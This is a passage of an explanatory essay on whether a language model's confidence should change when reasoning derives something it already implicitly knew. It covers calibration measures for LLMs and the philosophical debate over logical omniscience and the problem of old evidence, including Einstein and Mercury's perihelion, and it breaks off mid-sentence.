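# Should an AI's confidence change when it derives something it already implicitly knew?

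## What is the question, and what is needed to answer it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attach a probability to a claim, and that probability can change when the model writes out some reasoning first. For example, a user might ask a model with no search tool or documents how likely it is that exactly two of the South American countries bordering Brazil have a Pacific coast. The model gives 60%. When the user asks for reasoning, the model writes a page that lists the nine countries and the ocean, if any, that each one touches. It finds that only Colombia and Peru are on the Pacific, and raises its probability to 95%. The model could have produced every fact on that page beforehand, so its confidence rose without any new information from outside.

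Taken alone, the rise in confidence from 60% to 95% fits two readings. One is that the model learned something by making the count, because it had all the facts but had never put them together. The other is that writing out an argument made it more confident, as tends to happen whether or not the conclusion is right. It could have written an equally fluent argument that wrongly included Ecuador, which has a Pacific coast but no border with Brazil, and finished 95% sure that the answer was three.

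The question combines three others. The first is what should happen to a reasoner's confidence when it works out a consequence of what it already believes. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, mostly using scientists as their examples. The second is what does happen to the confidence of actual models, which requires experiments to answer. The third is how to tell whether a particular rise or fall in confidence was justified. Answering one of these does not answer the others. Even if a proof shows that an ideal reasoner may go from 60% to 95%, a particular model may have made the same change for a bad reason. Similarly, a particular rise in confidence may be unjustified in an experiment where models become more accurate on average.

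A *warranted change* in confidence is no larger than the derivation supports, which depends on how much more likely the derivation was if the claim is true than if it is false. An *artifact* is a change without that support. Either the measured number changed but the model's confidence did not, or the model's confidence changed for a reason unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### Probability and entailment

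Confidence here means the probability an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Philosophers call this credence. One traditional way to interpret the number is through betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open, so their confidence is 0.75.

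The standard rule for changing such numbers is *conditionalization*, which says that after learning E, the new probability of H is the old probability of H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

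A die makes this concrete; the example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology*. Someone rolls a fair die out of sight. Each face has probability 1/6, so a high number (4, 5 or 6) has probability 1/2. Now a reliable witness reports that the number is even. The faces 1, 3 and 5 drop to zero, while 2, 4 and 6 rise from 1/6 to 1/3 each. Two of those three are high, so the probability of a high number is now 2/3. In symbols,

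P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = (2/6) / (3/6) = 2/3.

The common scaling factor matters. The report "even" gives no reason to prefer 4 to 2, and conditionalization leaves their ratio alone.

One claim *entails* another when the second cannot be false if the first is true. "The number is 6" entails "the number is even". If A entails B, then B holds in every possibility in which A holds, so the probability of B given A is 1, and B can never be less probable than A. In the Brazil case, the facts about which countries border Brazil and which coasts each country has jointly entail the claim. On the standard theory, a reasoner certain of all those facts should therefore have been certain of the claim before writing out any reasoning, so the 60% was already a mistake. Conditionalization cannot correct this mistake, because the page of reasoning excludes no possibility that the facts had left open.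 The same feature causes the problem of old evidence, in which long-known facts seem unable to support a new theory.

### Explicit and implicit knowledge

Real reasoners do not keep every consequence of their beliefs in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people believe that there are eight planets. They also seem to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody supposes that the mind stores a separate sentence for each. A common response is to say that people *explicitly* believe what they have stored and *implicitly* believe what they could quickly derive from it.

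It is unclear how swift the derivation must be. Concluding that there are fewer than eleven planets takes no effort, counting Brazil's Pacific neighbours takes some, and proving a hard theorem may take centuries. The line between explicit and implicit beliefs is therefore fairly sharp under this criterion, but the line between implicit beliefs and what a person does not believe at all is blurry. Researchers in artificial intelligence have often used "implicit" more broadly, for everything that follows from what an agent believes, however long the derivation. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) objected to the usual formal models of belief at the time and proposed a logic that distinguishes explicit from implicit belief and is easier to compute with.

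A reasoner can also fail to use something it has stored. Someone may think plaid ties are hideous for years but seldom have the thought. "Implicit knowledge" therefore needs to include anything that an agent has stored, or that follows from what it has stored, but that the agent has not spelled out or cannot yet use for the question at hand. A model that is only 60% confident about Brazil may not have done the count, or it may have stored the fact that Ecuador does not touch Brazil but not used it in its first answer. Reasoning could help by inference in the first case and by recall in the second.

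### Language models and reasoning traces

A language model is a mathematical function (Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Its output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. To generate text, a program picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the function again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first pick may be "David" and the next, with "David" now part of the input, "Fincher". Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the function until its estimates closely match real text.

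In ordinary use those numbers stay fixed. When a model's confidence goes from 60% to 95% in the middle of a conversation, its stored knowledge has not changed, only the text in front of it. The part of that text that the model wrote while working towards an answer is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Developers now train many models to produce long traces before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference this can make with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once offered a sugar cube and made up a justification for each line. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

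Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so the trace works like scratch paper, keeping intermediate results and errors available for later steps.

The trace also changes what a confidence figure refers to. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model asked for its confidence before reasoning should estimate how often it would solve the question, averaged over all the traces it might write. Afterwards, it should estimate the chance that the answer it reached is right, given the trace it wrote. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, 60% is the right figure beforehand, and 95% may be right after a sound attempt and 10% after a botched one, without contradiction. The user in the Brazil case asked about a fixed claim, so both figures concern the same thing. But many experiments ask for the chance that the model's own answer is correct, and if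 that answer changes during reasoning, the before and after figures refer to different claims.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers have not settled whether a language model has confidence in the sense that a person does. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. Researchers have a few ways to measure confidence, but Keeling and Street add that even if models do have such states, the usual techniques might fail to track them.

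*Stated confidence* is the simplest reading. It is the number or phrase the model writes when asked how confident it is. The formats vary a good deal. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers ten grades from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". One format in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) lets the model answer or pass instead of giving a number. A right answer scores one point, a wrong one minus two and a pass zero, so answering has a better expected score than passing only when confidence is above two thirds. Stated confidence can differ from the other readings because it is itself generated text, which may depend on the wording of the request or on how people usually write about being sure.

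*Answer-token probability* measures confidence without asking the model to describe it. A researcher gives the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability it assigns to "True" as the next token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length; fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. One remedy, used in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 a score of 0.6. Answer-token probability can differ from other measures of confidence because it applies to specific wording. For example, "Fincher" and "David Fincher" make the same claim but compete for the same probability.

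To measure *agreement across samples*, researchers ask the model the same question many times and take the share of answers that match the most common one. If 95 runs out of 100 name Fincher, the reading is 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 40%. The figure depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. A model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time and so get a reading of 100%. If every run writes its own reasoning trace, agreement describes the model's behaviour on the question in general. To learn how one particular trace affected the answer, a researcher has to hold that trace fixed and resample only what follows it.

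A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes a line of work that uses probes because activations appear to carry information about whether a statement is true. A probe can estimate confidence before the model has written anything; Ghosh and colleagues apply theirs at the last token of the question. But they trained it to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether they would be correct. A probe may also pick up information the model doesn't use in its own answer.

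These readings differ in practice, so saying that a model's confidence rose from 60% to 95% means little without specifying which reading is meant.

### Calibration

We need a standard to judge whether 95% is too high. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true.

The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence (all those between 0.8 and 0.9, for example), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Zero is perfect. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating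 characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidences are ordered. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

These measures can disagree sharply. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence can look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A assigns 0.6 to every answer, while Model B assigns 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.2 to the four wrong ones.

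| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right answers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in the four wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero because all its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. But a user can't learn from this which four answers to throw away. Model B has a worse ECE because its confidence is off by 0.1 on the right answers and 0.2 on the wrong ones, yet its confidence perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

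The Brier score reflects the difference because, as Ghosh and colleagues explain, it adds a squared form of calibration error to the uncertainty of the task and subtracts *resolution*. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average. The uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and is 0.24 for both models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24. Model B has a calibration term of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.24, which cancels the uncertainty, so its score is 0.022.

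All of these measures are calculated over a batch of answers. Calibration therefore describes the many claims that the model puts at 95% after similar reasoning, not a single claim about Brazil's neighbours held at 95%.

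## Why does standard probability theory say that nothing should change?

On the standard theory, the Brazil model's 60% was a mistake from the start, and its reasoning had nothing to add. The argument for this needs only three axioms, which Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, gives in roughly this form:

1. No claim has a probability below 0.
2. A necessary truth has probability 1.
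3. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Let F be all the relevant facts about borders and coasts taken together, and let C be the claim that exactly two of Brazil's neighbours have a Pacific coast. F entails C, so C can be true in two ways, with F or without it. These exclude each other, so by the third axiom

P(C) = P(F) + P(C and not F).

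The last term cannot be negative, so P(C) is at least as large as P(F). A model that assigns 90% probability to the facts must assign at least 90% to the count.

Under the second axiom, the model also can't change its confidence in any claim by conditionalizing on the fact that F entails C. The statement "if F, then C", or L for short, is a necessary truth, so the axiom gives it probability 1. The probability of any claim H given L is P(H and L) / P(L), which equals P(H) because P(L) = 1.

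Philosophers call the resulting requirement *logical omniscience*. According to Smithies, a reasoner must be certain of every logical truth, equally confident in logically equivalent claims, and at least as confident in each consequence of a claim as in the claim itself. Such a reasoner has already taken account of every derivation and never has trouble remembering. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that standard Bayesianism, which combines these axioms with conditionalization, assumes that everything is instantly accessible.

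### Bets and accuracy

One argument for this severe requirement, the Dutch Book argument, uses bets. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of F but only 60% sure of C, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices. Each ticket pays a dollar if its claim is true. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on F for 90 cents and buys a ticket on C from the agent for 60 cents. The agent is now 30 cents down and can't win the money back, because whenever the agent's ticket on F pays, the bookmaker's ticket on C pays too.

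A second argument is that anyone who breaks the axioms has less accurate attitudes than someone who obeys them. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* describes this argument as very popular at present. For example, if the same agent moves both confidences to 0.75, its Brier score improves (falls) in every possible case.

| Possible case | Result of the two bets | Brier score at 0.9 and 0.6 | Brier score at 0.75 and 0.75 |
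|---|---|---|---|
| F and C both true | loses $0.30 | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| F false, C true | loses $1.30 | 0.485 | 0.313 |
| F and C both false | loses $0.30 | 0.585 | 0.563 |

Both arguments depend on the table having no row where F is true and C is false. In that case the agent would win 70 cents, and its original confidences would be the more accurate pair. The row is missing because the combination is impossible, but an agent that hasn't done the derivation doesn't know that. In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) argues that someone who bets against a necessary truth loses whatever happens, but that this doesn't make them irrational if they could not have known the truth was necessary.

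Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, adds that people can decline bets, or care about things other than the stakes. He concludes that obeying the axioms is only one way to avoid a guaranteed loss. The arguments are therefore stronger for a reasoner that can already see all the entailments than for one that can't, such as the AI in question.

### An ideal that nobody meets

Defenders of logical omniscience can accept this and say that they are describing an ideal, as Smithies does. He grants that no human could comply, since there are infinitely many logical truths and no limit to how complicated they get. But in chess and morality, for instance, people use standards that no human can meet to judge some performances better than others.

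Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact would be as good an ideal as logical omniscience, and nobody thinks rationality requires it. Smithies answers with an example from David Christensen. Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry knows this danger too, but has no idea that Kelly is near a cub. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. A reasoner who removed every lapse like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, whereas no amount of good reasoning would tell Cherry where Kelly is. Like Kelly, the Brazil model at 60% has failed to draw a conclusion from what it already knows.

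The ideal can be terrible advice. In Christensen's example, someone who has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times should still not bet their house against a nickel that it is correct. Smithies replies that ideal standards require taking the bet, while ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, require refusing it. Ordinary standards also do not require people to get as close to the ideal probabilities as they can. People who cannot tell 50 theorems from 50 anti-theorems should give each one a probability of 0.5, although the ideal values are 1 for the theorems and 0 for the anti-theorems.

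On Smithies's account, someone who proves a theorem is better placed than someone who guesses it, but both had the same justification for believing it all along. The experience of proving it only enables the first person to use that justification, so their confidence may rise without any gain in evidence.

Not everyone accepts logical omniscience even as an ideal. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that this ideal can conflict with proportioning belief to evidence, because even an infallible agent would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that its logical beliefs were irrational. Other philosophers have proposed weaker norms for limited reasoners.

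### Glymour's problem

The claim that a derivation only corrects a mistake is much harder to accept in science than in counting Brazil's neighbours. Glymour pointed out that scientists commonly argue for new theories from facts established long before. Copernicus relied on observations made over millennia, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws.

On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose scientists already know E when somebody proposes H.

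1. Because they know E, P(E) = 1.
2. So "not E" has probability 0, and the possibilities in which H is true and E is false have no probability either. Hence P(H and E) = P(H).
3. Therefore P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

If evidence E is already certain, conditionalizing on it leaves the probability of a theory H unchanged. Glymour called the conclusion that old evidence cannot confirm new theory an absurdity. Treating E as slightly less than certain doesn't help much. If H entails E and P(E) is 0.99, conditionalizing on E divides the probability of H by 0.99, which would raise it from 10% to about 10.1%.

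### Mercury, 1915

Glymour's main example was the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. When astronomers subtracted everything that Newton's theory could explain, such as the pull of the other planets, some of the movement remained. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, gives the observed remainder as 45 seconds of arc per century, plus or minus 5, which is about one degree every 8,000 years.

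Astronomers became sure of the anomaly gradually. According to Glymour, Urbain Le Verrier first computed it in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both used the first terms of an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used a method without that weakness and got virtually the same value as Newcomb. Meanwhile, people had proposed various repairs to the Newtonian picture, including dust between Mercury and the Sun, but careful study of the region found no evidence of it, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury*.

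Einstein had been interested in the problem since at least 1907. In June 1913 he worked on it with his friend Michele Besso, using an early version of his theory of gravitation (Einstein Papers Project, *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*). He abandoned those equations in 1915, and on 18 November he published a paper that derived an advance of 43 seconds of arc per century (Weinstein, 2022, *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*). The final equations of general relativity followed on 25 November and did not change the Mercury result (MathPages, *Conquering the Perihelion*).

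Einstein wrote that discovering he could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit gave him heart palpitations. Glymour says other physicists found the argument enormously forceful, and he conjectures that without it the British would not have sent their 1919 eclipse expedition to test whether the Sun bends starlight. This rise in confidence came from a calculation Einstein made in November 1915. Standard probability theory makes the rise doubly hard to explain, because the anomaly already had a probability of about 1, and so did the fact that general relativity entails it.

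### Two questions about old evidence

*A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) distinguishes two problems. The dynamic problem is to explain why confidence in general relativity rose in 1915. The static problem is whether Mercury's orbit supports general relativity at all, which a student can ask today, long after everyone's confidence has settled.

Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, tried to reduce the static question to a dynamic one. He suggested that E confirms a theory once, when someone learns E and their confidence in the theory rises, and that E is evidence for the theory afterwards because that event took place. Eells himself gives an example that shows a strange consequence of this view. Suppose a theory has probability 0.5 at first, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises the probability from 0.5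 to 0.7 for people who learn it first, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 for people who already know F. Once both groups know E and F, they have the same confidence in the theory but disagree about whether E is evidence for it. Learning about Mercury's orbit also cannot have been such an event for general relativity, because the theory did not exist yet.

### The classical reply

One response is to ask how confident people would have been in E if they had not known it. This works for coins. A statistician who sees two heads in three tosses can test whether the coin is fair by using the probability of that result before the tosses. But Glymour objects that astronomers did not learn of Mercury's anomaly at a single moment. Van Fraassen doubts that anyone can say what scientists would have thought if nobody had noticed it. Science would have had to develop very differently, and such scientists might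 not have understood Einstein's theory or seen its relevance to the planets.

Rosenkrantz (1983), in *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian*, avoids imaginary histories. He treats the probability of E given a hypothesis as a timeless relation between two propositions, much like entailment. It doesn't matter who knows E, or since when. The overall probability of E then comes from the competing hypotheses, each weighted by its own probability:

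P(E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ)P(Hₙ).

Howson applies this to Mercury. General relativity predicts 43, well within the observed range of 40 to 50, so he sets the probability of the observation given general relativity at 1. Newtonian theory predicts no remainder, and the observed one is nine times its margin of error, so the probability given Newton is extremely small. Howson does not commit himself to exact figures. For illustration, make it 0.001 and give general relativity a prior probability, before taking account of Mercury, of only 5%:

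P(E) = (1 × 0.05) + (0.001 × 0.95) = 0.05095

P(general relativity | E) = 0.05 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.98.

A prior of 1% would still give 91%, but the prior does matter. Howson gives the example of a coin tossed 100 times and a hypothesis that the exact number of heads observed was bound to occur and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. Nobody would say that the tosses support this hypothesis, even though it makes the result certain and the hypothesis of a fair coin does not.

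The result also depends on which rival theories are included. Howson takes Newtonian theory to be the only serious alternative at the time. But Rosenkrantz quotes Glymour's observation that several theories could fit Mercury's orbit if their supporters adjusted an arbitrary parameter. Rosenkrantz handles such theories by averaging over the parameter's possible settings. If a theory allows any advance from 0 to 100 seconds of arc, all equally likely, it gives the observed range a probability of 0.1. If that theory and general relativity each start at 5%, leaving 90% for Newtonian theory, general relativity ends at 89% instead of 98%. Theories that nobody has thought of are a worse problem because no one can say how probable they make E. Glymour raised this objection to an earlier use of the same formula, and added that leaving those theories out makes the probabilities incoherent.

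The reply also has the drawback that the P in these equations cannot be anyone's actual confidence, because a person who knows E is certain of it. Howson defended the subjective view, on which probabilities are personal degrees of belief, for decades before he gave it up over this problem. Mayo (2017) discusses his change of mind in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence*. In the comments there, the statistician Bill Jefferys was unimpressed by the puzzle because he thinks P(E) has no meaning until the background information is specified, and that information need not include E.

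### Does it explain the rise?

This answer to the static question seems largely right to anyone willing to use probabilities in Howson's way. Mercury's orbit supports general relativity because we would expect that orbit under general relativity but not under Newton's theory.

For the dynamic question, we can run the calculation for the day before Einstein found his result and for the day after. His equations entailed the advance on both days, so the probability of E given the theory is 1 and the answer is 98% both times.

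Howson thinks that standard probability theory nevertheless justifies Einstein's increased confidence. He imagines telling a reasoning robot that general relativity entails the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but a robot that obeyed the probability axioms would not need to be told. The remaining explanation is that Einstein had been less confident than his evidence warranted, and the derivation brought him closer to the right level. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment was the immediate cause of Einstein's increased confidence but denies that it was evidence, remarking that a drug might also make someone believe more strongly in general relativity.

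As the remark shows, the calculation doesn't account for how Einstein reached 98%. A drug that happened to take him there would also have left him with exactly the confidence that the evidence supports. The calculation also assumes that the entailment holds, so it gives no figure for someone whose apparent derivation may contain a mistake, as the model's would in the Brazil example if it counted Ecuador.

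Rosenkrantz observed that Einstein's success was not assured. Einstein wanted a reasonably simple theory that satisfied the general principle of relativity, and there might have been none that fitted Mercury's orbit. Finding one confirmed the hypothesis that such a theory exists. This explains why the result was exciting, but it reintroduces uncertainty that the axioms rule out. Whether a theory of a given form fits figures already on record is a mathematical question, and a logically omniscient reasoner would know the answer.

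Howson concedes that under the usual axioms, learning a mathematical truth cannot confirm anything. He finds this no more troubling than the fact that no computer can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. Nobody takes that fact as a reason to weaken deductive logic. He therefore rejects Daniel Garber's proposal to treat the discovery of the entailment as the new evidence. But he also notes that mathematicians discuss how probable unproved conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis are, and he sees a pressing need to make Bayesian sense of this.

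Van Fraassen thought the debate had treated two problems as one. The first was to define confirmation in terms of personal probability, which he considered a mistake from the start. Confirmation was traditionally a relation between evidence and theory alone, and the Bayesian definition adds somebody's prior opinion. The second problem, which he considered real, was that a person's opinion of a hypothesis improves when they realize that it fits what they already knew, and any account of opinion has to allow for this. He thought this happens because people can express their judgments only in words and don't perfectly understand what they mean by them. They may discover that a theory implies something they have long believed, or that a cherished belief has very odd consequences. He said this has nothing to do with scientific method in particular.

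## Can discovering that a theory entails known facts count as evidence?

Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when he discovered in November 1915 that his theory entailed it. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposed treating that discovery as the evidence. If H is a theory and E is a known fact, a scientist can be certain of E but unsure of X, the sentence "H entails E". When a calculation shows that X is true, the scientist conditionalizes on X as on any other new evidence, and P(H | X) may be higher than P(H) even though E is old. Learning of this kind is called *logical learning*.

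Garber thought it absurd to deny that such a discovery can count as evidence. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. On the standard theory, only ignorance of the prime is irrational.

He also considered an alternative that the statistician I. J. Good had suggested. On learning X, the agent sets P(E | H) to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again. This gives little guidance, because the agent can restore coherence by raising P(H), lowering it or leaving it alone. It also changes nothing for old evidence, because if P(E) is already 1, so is P(E | H).

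### Making room for doubt about logic

Garber kept the probability axioms and still left X uncertain by using a smaller language. Some Bayesians imagine a scientific robot whose language can express everything science might ever need. Garber instead imagined a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, which here are H, E and X. The calculator treats each one as a single unit with no internal structure, so it allows every combination of true and false. This blocks the Dutch Book argument, which needs a set of bets that loses in every possible case, because a bet against X wins in the cases where X is false.

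A bare unit could mean anything, so Garber adds a constraint that makes X behave like entailment:

P(H and E and X) = P(H and X).

Under this constraint, the case where H and X are true and E is false has zero probability, so anyone certain of H and X must be certain of E. The constraint is weak because, as Garber points out, it would also hold if X meant "H and E".

He then proves two things. An agent that obeys both the axioms and the constraint can be unsure of every entailment at once, apart from trivial cases. And suppose E is certain, and P(H) and P(X) have any starting values strictly between 0 and 1. Trivial cases aside, infinitely many probability assignments with those values make P(H | X) greater than P(H). In his example both start at 0.4:

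| | X true | X false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

P(H | X) is 0.3 / 0.4, so the discovery takes H from 40% to 75%.

This proves only that a rise is possible. Keep the same totals, but put 0.1 in the cell where H and X are both true and 0.3 in each of the others, and the same discovery lowers H from 40% to 25%. In a note, Garber gives the exact condition that separates the two outcomes: X raises H if and only if X is more probable given H than given not-H. In terms of odds,

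odds of H after learning X = odds of H before × P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).

In his example the two probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. Their ratio is 4.5, which raises the odds on H from 2:3 to 3:1. If H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws, nobody should expect a ratio above 1. But Garber could not find an illuminating general description of the cases where people should expect such a ratio, and much of the later work tries to provide one.

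### When should the discovery raise confidence?

Eells distinguishes three cases. If the theory came before the evidence, the evidence raised confidence in the ordinary way when it arrived. If the evidence came first and somebody designed the theory to explain it, the designer already knew that the theory entails the evidence, so their confidence should not change. Learning of the entailment matters only in the third case, when the evidence came first and the theory's author had other aims. Mercury's orbit is an example according to Howson, who says that Einstein did not use the anomaly to construct general relativity.

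Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published in the same volume as Garber's paper, uses Newton and the tides as an example. Jeffrey conjectures that Newton expected his theory of gravitation to explain the tides before he knew the details, such as that they are highest when the Sun and Moon line up with the Earth. Suppose an agent is certain that E is true and that H entails either E or not-E, but has not worked out which one H entails. Jeffrey credits the philosopher David Lewis with the idea behind the following proof.

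1. If H is true, everything it entails is true. E is true, so a true H cannot entail not-E.
2. H entails one or the other, so if H is true, it entails E. Hence P(X | H) = 1.
3. By Bayes' theorem, P(H | X) = P(X | H)P(H) / P(X) = P(H) / P(X).

If P(H) is 0.2 and P(X) is 0.5, a calculation that yields E doubles the probability of H to 0.4. A calculation that yielded not-E would have refuted H. Each outcome had a probability of 0.5, and the average of 0.4 and 0 is 0.2, the agent's starting probability. The less likely the calculation was to yield E, the more that result raises the probability of H. If P(X) were 0.25, the probability of H would rise to 0.8.

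The weak point is the assumption that the agent is certain H entails one or the other. The philosopher John Earman, quoted by Sprenger, objected in 1992 that the historical case contradicts this assumption. Einstein's published explanation of Mercury's orbit was incomplete because he had not proved that his solution of the field equations was the only one for the relevant boundary conditions. If he could not be certain after the calculation that his equations settled the matter, nobody in his position could have been certain beforehand.

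Jeffrey has a weaker version, which he worked out with help from John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. The agent need not be certain that H entails anything about E. It is enough if learning that H entails either E or not-E, without learning which, would not lower its confidence in H. Write Y for "H entails not-E". Since H cannot be true if Y is,

P(H | X) = P(H | X or Y) × (P(X) + P(Y)) / P(X).

The last factor is greater than 1 as long as Y has some probability, so the probability of H must rise. Without a condition like this, the result can fail. Jeffrey imagines discovering that a theory of acupuncture entails the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light's wavelength as it leaves a massive body. The theory probably entails this because it is inconsistent and so entails everything, which means the discovery should lower confidence in it.

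But the condition has odd consequences. If the agent considers X and Y equally likely, the last factor is 2, so learning X must at least double the probability of H. Eells points out that this is impossible if H starts at 0.6. He also finds it odd that a theory should become less credible merely because it turns out to imply nothing about some subject. Sprenger thinks Jeffrey has confused reasons to pursue a theory with reasons to believe it. Newton had good reason to pursue a theory that would make definite claims about the tides, but such claims don't make a theory more likely to be true. If anything, they give it more ways to be wrong, as Karl Popper argued.

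Eells describes an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise implications for Mercury and pessimistically expects them to be wrong. The following numbers would fit such a person:

| What the calculation might reveal | Probability | Probability of H in that case |
|---|---|---|
| H entails E | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| H entails not-E | 0.5 | 0 |
| H entails neither | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The investigator's initial probability for H is 0.08 + 0 + 0.22 = 0.3. Learning only that the equations give either the right value or a wrong one lowers this to 0.08 / 0.6, or about 0.13, which violates Jeffrey's condition. But learning that they give the right value raises it to 0.8.

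Earman suggested a different condition that does cover this case, namely that H must be more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor not-E. Discovering the entailment then raises the probability of H, because H's starting probability is an average of the three figures in the right-hand column, and 0.8 is the largest of them. Sprenger objects that this condition comes too close to assuming what Earman set out to prove.

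### Theories and their rivals

In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson proposed conditions that compare H with its best rival. They also replaced "H entails E" with the broader "H adequately explains E". Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, welcome that change because scientists often value explanations that fall short of a proof. Either theory may or may not explain E, which gives four cases, and the conditions rank the probability of H across them. These figures are one set that satisfies the ranking:

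| | Rival does not explain E | Rival explains E |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| H does not explain E | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Hartmann and Fitelson require H to be more probable when it alone explains E (0.8 in the table) than when only the rival does (0.1) or when neither does (0.3). When both theories explain E (0.4), H must be more probable than when only the rival does, and at least as probable as when neither does.

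The result follows from comparing two averages. The probability of H given that it explains E is an average of the top row, weighted by how likely the rival is to succeed. The probability of H given that it does not explain E is a similar average of the bottom row. No figure in the bottom row exceeds any figure in the top row, so unless the weights are extreme, the top average is higher and learning that H explains E raises the probability of H. The agent does not have to be certain in advance that H bears on E.

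Eva and Hartmann found a gap in the conditions. The conditions allow H to have a probability of 0.9 when both H and its rival explain E, 0.5 when only H does, 0.4 when neither does, and 0.1 when only the rival does. Suppose an agent thinks it 70% likely that both explain E and gives each of the other cases 10%. Its probability for H starts at 0.73 and drops to 0.5 when it learns that H explains E and the rival does not, which cannot be right. Eva and Hartmann close the gap by requiring H to be equally probable when both theories explain E and when neither does.

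They then argue, more simply, that Mercury's orbit supported general relativity in 1915 because general relativity was the only available theory that explained it. The repairs to Newton's theory, such as Le Verrier's unseen planet Vulcan, were not serious competitors by then. If someone proved that a large family of incompatible theories all explained the orbit, no member would gain much support.

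Let A be the claim that H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. Eva and Hartmann assume only that H is more probable if A is true than if A is false. They update with a rule that Jeffrey devised for learning that stops short of certainty:

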